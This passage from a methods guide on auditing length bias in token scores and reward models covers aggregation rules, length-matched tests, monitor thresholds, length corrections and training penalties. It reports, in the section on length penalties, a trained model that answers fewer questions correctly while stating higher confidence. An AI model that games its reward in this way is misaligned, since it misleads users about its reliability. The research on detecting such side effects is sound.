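In the example, the sum passes 88% of questions when the true answer is shorter and 20% when it is longer. The overall pass rate, like preference accuracy, depends on the mix of lengths. If the two groups swapped sizes, the sum would pass 48% overall and the mean 63%.

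An audit of scores for single texts needs a separate result for each range of lengths, including a narrow range for the longest texts. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorted responses by length and divided them into quarters. Its proposed detector had an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980 in every quarter, but only 0.865 on the longest tenth of responses. The longest quarter ran from 174 to 854 characters, so its overall AUROC hid the drop. The 0.865 is uncertain because that tenth had only 31 responses, but it matters most for long texts.

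Matching answers by length can remove the length difference between groups. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) compared hallucinated and sound answers from the same length bins, then tested whether a classifier using only length could still tell them apart. Its AUROC was close to chance, between 0.500 and 0.530, in all eight combinations of model and dataset. This check is needed because wide bins could leave much of the length difference in place.

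The invented test has 40 matched pairs, and the model passes 24 of them under both rules. The 95% interval for this 60% pass rate runs from about 45% to 74%, so the model may be no better than chance. The developer needs more pairs of equal length before drawing a conclusion.

### 5. Add filler and delete repetition

Texts in different length bands may differ in quality as well as length. Editing the same text can change its length without changing its content. The developer should try several filler phrases and have people or another model confirm that the edits leave the content unchanged.

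In the example, the developer adds a routine closing phrase to the losing answer in each pair. Predictable filler raises an answer's mean log-probability but never its sum, so the winning answer changes on 46 questions when scored by the mean and on none when scored by the sum.

Deleting a redundant sentence from the losing answer has the opposite effect, changing the sum's choice on 31 questions and the mean's on 6. A developer who tested only padding would have concluded that the sum was safe. It also helps to delete a sentence that the answer needs, as Zheng did with reasoning steps. If this raises the score as much as deleting a redundant sentence does, the score isn't measuring whether the answer is complete.

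### 6. Score by bytes or with another tokenizer

If a conclusion holds per token but not per byte, it may depend on how the tokenizer splits words. In the example, dividing by bytes instead of tokens changes which response has the best mean score on nine questions. If most of those questions involve drug names or foreign surnames, which tokenizers tend to split into several pieces, the per-token result is unreliable for such questions. Testing another tokenizer usually means testing another model and comparing the two models per byte.

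In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. They measured how probable each response was under one language model relative to the others in a panel of ten, and divided by the response's length in bytes. The average absolute correlation between this measure and reward was weak, at about 0.1. The correlations were still statistically significant when the researchers divided by tokens or characters instead, so the choice of divisor didn't create them.

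### 7. Set thresholds at the lengths found in use

A single false positive rate can hide large differences between short and long texts. A monitor that flags 1% of harmless texts overall might flag 0.2% of the short ones, which make up 90% of the total, and 8.2% of the long ones. This can happen even when the score depends little on length overall. The method in *Lowest Span Confidence* correlated less with length than a rule based on the least confident word, but its false positive rate still rose for the longest responses.

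The developer therefore needs enough harmless texts similar in length to those the monitor will see. If a monitor flags none of n harmless texts, the 95% upper limit on its false alarm rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% on book-length documents takes about 300 such documents with no alarms, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

### 8. Choose the rule before seeing the test results

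Trying several rules and reporting the best one exaggerates accuracy. Suppose six rules are all 60% accurate. On 200 questions, chance shifts each result by about 3.5 points, and the best of six independent results would average 64.4%. The exaggeration is smaller when the rules share token scores, because their results are not independent, but it can still exceed the gap between two rules.

A developer should choose the rule based on the score's purpose and separate development data, then also report results under the other rules. In the example, someone who looked at the totals first would choose the sum because it beats the mean by two points, even though it mostly measures length.

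### A rule's bias or a learned preference

A score can favour long texts because of how the rule combines token scores, or because the model producing them has learned to score some feature of long texts highly. Suppose a reward model gives the 50 tokens of a short answer an average of 0.1. If the 150 tokens of a longer version also average 0.1, the sum rises from 5 to 15 and the mean stays the same, so the preference comes entirely from summing. If they average 0.2, the sum rises to 30 and the mean doubles, because the reward model scores the longer wording higher per token. Switching to the mean won't remove that preference.

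A higher mean log-probability doesn't imply a learned preference, because later tokens are usually easier to predict, which can raise the mean for longer responses. Comparing only the tokens that both versions of a response share, such as the sentence that states the answer, shows whether the model scores the same words differently.

Deletions can similarly separate the effect of the aggregation rule from changes in the reward model's scores, as Zheng describes for products of step scores. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, for a product of 0.648. Deleting the middle step without rescoring the others gives 0.81. If the reward model then rescores the shortened solution and gives the remaining steps 0.8 and 0.85, the product is 0.68. Removing a factor raised the product by 0.162, and rescoring lowered it by 0.13 because the reward model gave the remaining steps lower scores when the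 middle step was missing.

A score read from a single position is a useful comparison because it involves no sum or average. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested a confidence score based on an answer's first token. On the question set TriviaQA, the score's correlation with answer length ranged from −0.11 to −0.25 across three models. Wrong answers tend to be longer and less confident, so the paper removed the linear effect of correctness. The correlations shrank to between −0.05 and −0.18 on TriviaQA, and to between −0.02 and −0.04 on another question set, PopQA. Length was therefore mostly a sign of wrong answers on PopQA, but on TriviaQA some dependence on length remained that averaging can't explain.

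### Reward models that read the whole response

Fein and colleagues tested whether five reward models had learned a preference about length. For each school mathematics problem in GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a correct and an incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then lengthened the correct solution to an average of 477 words without changing the answer. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one.

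| Reward model | Concise | Verbose | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they have similar lengths. Its 83.7% score reflects a preference for long text, and always picking the longer solution would also win most of the verbose comparisons. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers curated the training data to remove a preference for verbose answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such curation can overcorrect.

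These reward models have a final layer that turns the model's internal state into one number for the whole response, so there are no token scores to combine. Fein and colleagues examine that state at the last token. DeBERTa's final layer may read a different position, but it also produces only one number. There is therefore no reason to divide that number by length, and there is no other aggregation rule to try. The biases are learned. Attention inside the model may dilute a short passage in a long text, but a developer can't change that by choosing a different formula. Steps 3 to 5 and 7 of the audit still apply.

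For the correction in the last column, Fein and colleagues subtract the average internal state for concise correct solutions from the average for verbose ones, which gives a direction that represents verbosity. They then remove the component along that direction from each response's internal state before the final layer computes the reward. This restores most of AllenAI-Llama-8B's lost accuracy but reduces DeBERTa's to chance. However, the rewrites may differ in more than length, and any mistakes that the 8-billion-parameter model introduced would also lower the verbose scores.

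Ordinary correlations would have given the wrong impression of how the newer models treat length. AllenAI-Llama-8B penalized length when the answer stayed the same and only the wording grew, but its rewards had a positive rank correlation with length (0.369) on the varied responses of RewardBench2. That may be because longer responses in that benchmark are better or answer different kinds of questions.

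### Statistical length correction

Some methods estimate the average score at each length and subtract it:

corrected score = score − average score at that length.

Subtracting the fitted length trend from the scores is right only if true quality doesn't depend on length. Suppose a reward model adds two points per 100 words regardless of quality, and longer answers are also better by one point per 100 words. The fitted trend is three points per 100 words. Subtracting it removes both the bias and the real difference in quality, so a thorough answer scores no higher than a thin one. A developer can check the assumption by having people grade a sample of answers and testing whether the grades change with length. If they do, the correction has to add the trend in the grades back, as Vashurin and colleagues did for uncertainty scores.

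Pooling different prompts can also bias a length correction against longer answers. Suppose factual questions get 100-word answers that score 1, and essay prompts get 500-word answers that score 5, but length doesn't affect the score among answers to the same prompt. The fitted trend is one point per 100 words. After subtracting this trend, two equally good essays of 450 and 550 words, which both scored 5, score 0.5 and −0.5.

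*Reward Bias Substitution* found signs of this in a published method that subtracts a smooth curve. On responses pooled from AlpacaEval, the method reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer models had negative correlations after the correction, three of them stronger than before. Those are the correlations that matter for best-of-N selection, which compares answers to the same prompt. The length-controlled win rate fell below the uncorrected level for two reward models and improved for two others. One model's selections on GSM8K became 3.6 points less accurate.

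### Penalties that move the problem

*Reward Bias Substitution* also tested a length penalty during training. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using one of the Skywork reward models and subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

| | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
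| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened responses, as intended, and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged. But at the stronger setting, the model answered fewer open questions correctly while stating higher confidence. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed close to the original model's, so reinforcement learning alone wasn't the cause. The paper argues that penalizing length discourages hedging, which reward models tend to score low anyway.

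The term "bias substitution" fits these results only partly. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for final accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. The practical warning still applies, because a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the penalty a success.

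The paper then reviewed 30 published attempts to reduce biases in preference learning. Many of the methods may work, but none of the attempts reported enough evidence to certify success. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, though in two of those the drop appeared only when the researchers re-evaluated the methods. Another 12 showed improvement on the trained model's outputs but didn't track enough other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on the trained model's quality.

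#### Why a fixed benchmark can't settle the question

The paper proves that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. For example, a reward model might give equal credit for length, confidence and quality when only quality matters, and a correction might remove the credit for length. Training increases the features that earn credit and any features that tend to accompany them in the starting model's outputs, so removing the credit for length has different side effects in different starting models. The table follows the proof's construction. Its first two columns of numbers show correlations between features, and the last two show the effect of the correction.

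| Starting model | Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The correction succeeds for A. For B it improves quality but also changes confidence. For C it changes confidence and lowers quality, which the paper calls harmful substitution, and for D it only lowers quality. A benchmark gives the same result in all four cases because it scores the same responses with the same reward model. Knowing the true quality of every benchmark response wouldn't help tell the cases apart, because they differ only in what the starting models write.

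The paper's definition counts any change in confidence as redirection, and confidence falls for B and C. Reversing the sign of that correlation would make confidence rise without affecting the proof. The proof also depends on the benchmark responses coming from somewhere other than the starting model. If the starting model wrote them, a developer can reweight them to estimate the effects of training, but the estimate is poor when the trained model writes things that the starting model rarely would.

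Benchmarks remain useful as a rough guide. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation with optimization results of 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But models with similar accuracy led to substantially different results.

#### Testing on the optimized model's own outputs

The paper advises developers to use the corrected reward for best-of-N selection or a short training run, and then examine the outputs. They should measure true quality with a judge independent of the reward, and track at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They should also repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families. If quality falls, they can try the correction at partial strength to see whether it was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction is probably removing something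 useful.

Auditors should also report the spread of rewards. Halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged, but in training with a KL penalty it has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

A developer who replaces a sum with a mean in preference optimization is trying to correct for length, and *Reward Bias Substitution* classifies SimPO as a length correction. To justify the change, the developer has to read and grade what the newly trained model writes, because higher accuracy on held-out pairs is not enough.

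### What to report

A paper that relies on token scores should report:

- the exact rule, including the divisor, the tokens it covers and the treatment of the end symbol
- when and why the researchers chose that rule
- the result under at least the sum, the mean and one other plausible rule, with the number of reversed decisions
- the accuracy of a predictor that sees only length
- results by length range and on length-matched examples, with sample sizes
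- the effect of added filler and deleted repetition
- error rates at the lengths the system will meet in use, if it has a threshold
- length, quality and other likely side effects in the trained model's own outputs, if the score is a training target
- the token scores themselves, including those for edited texts
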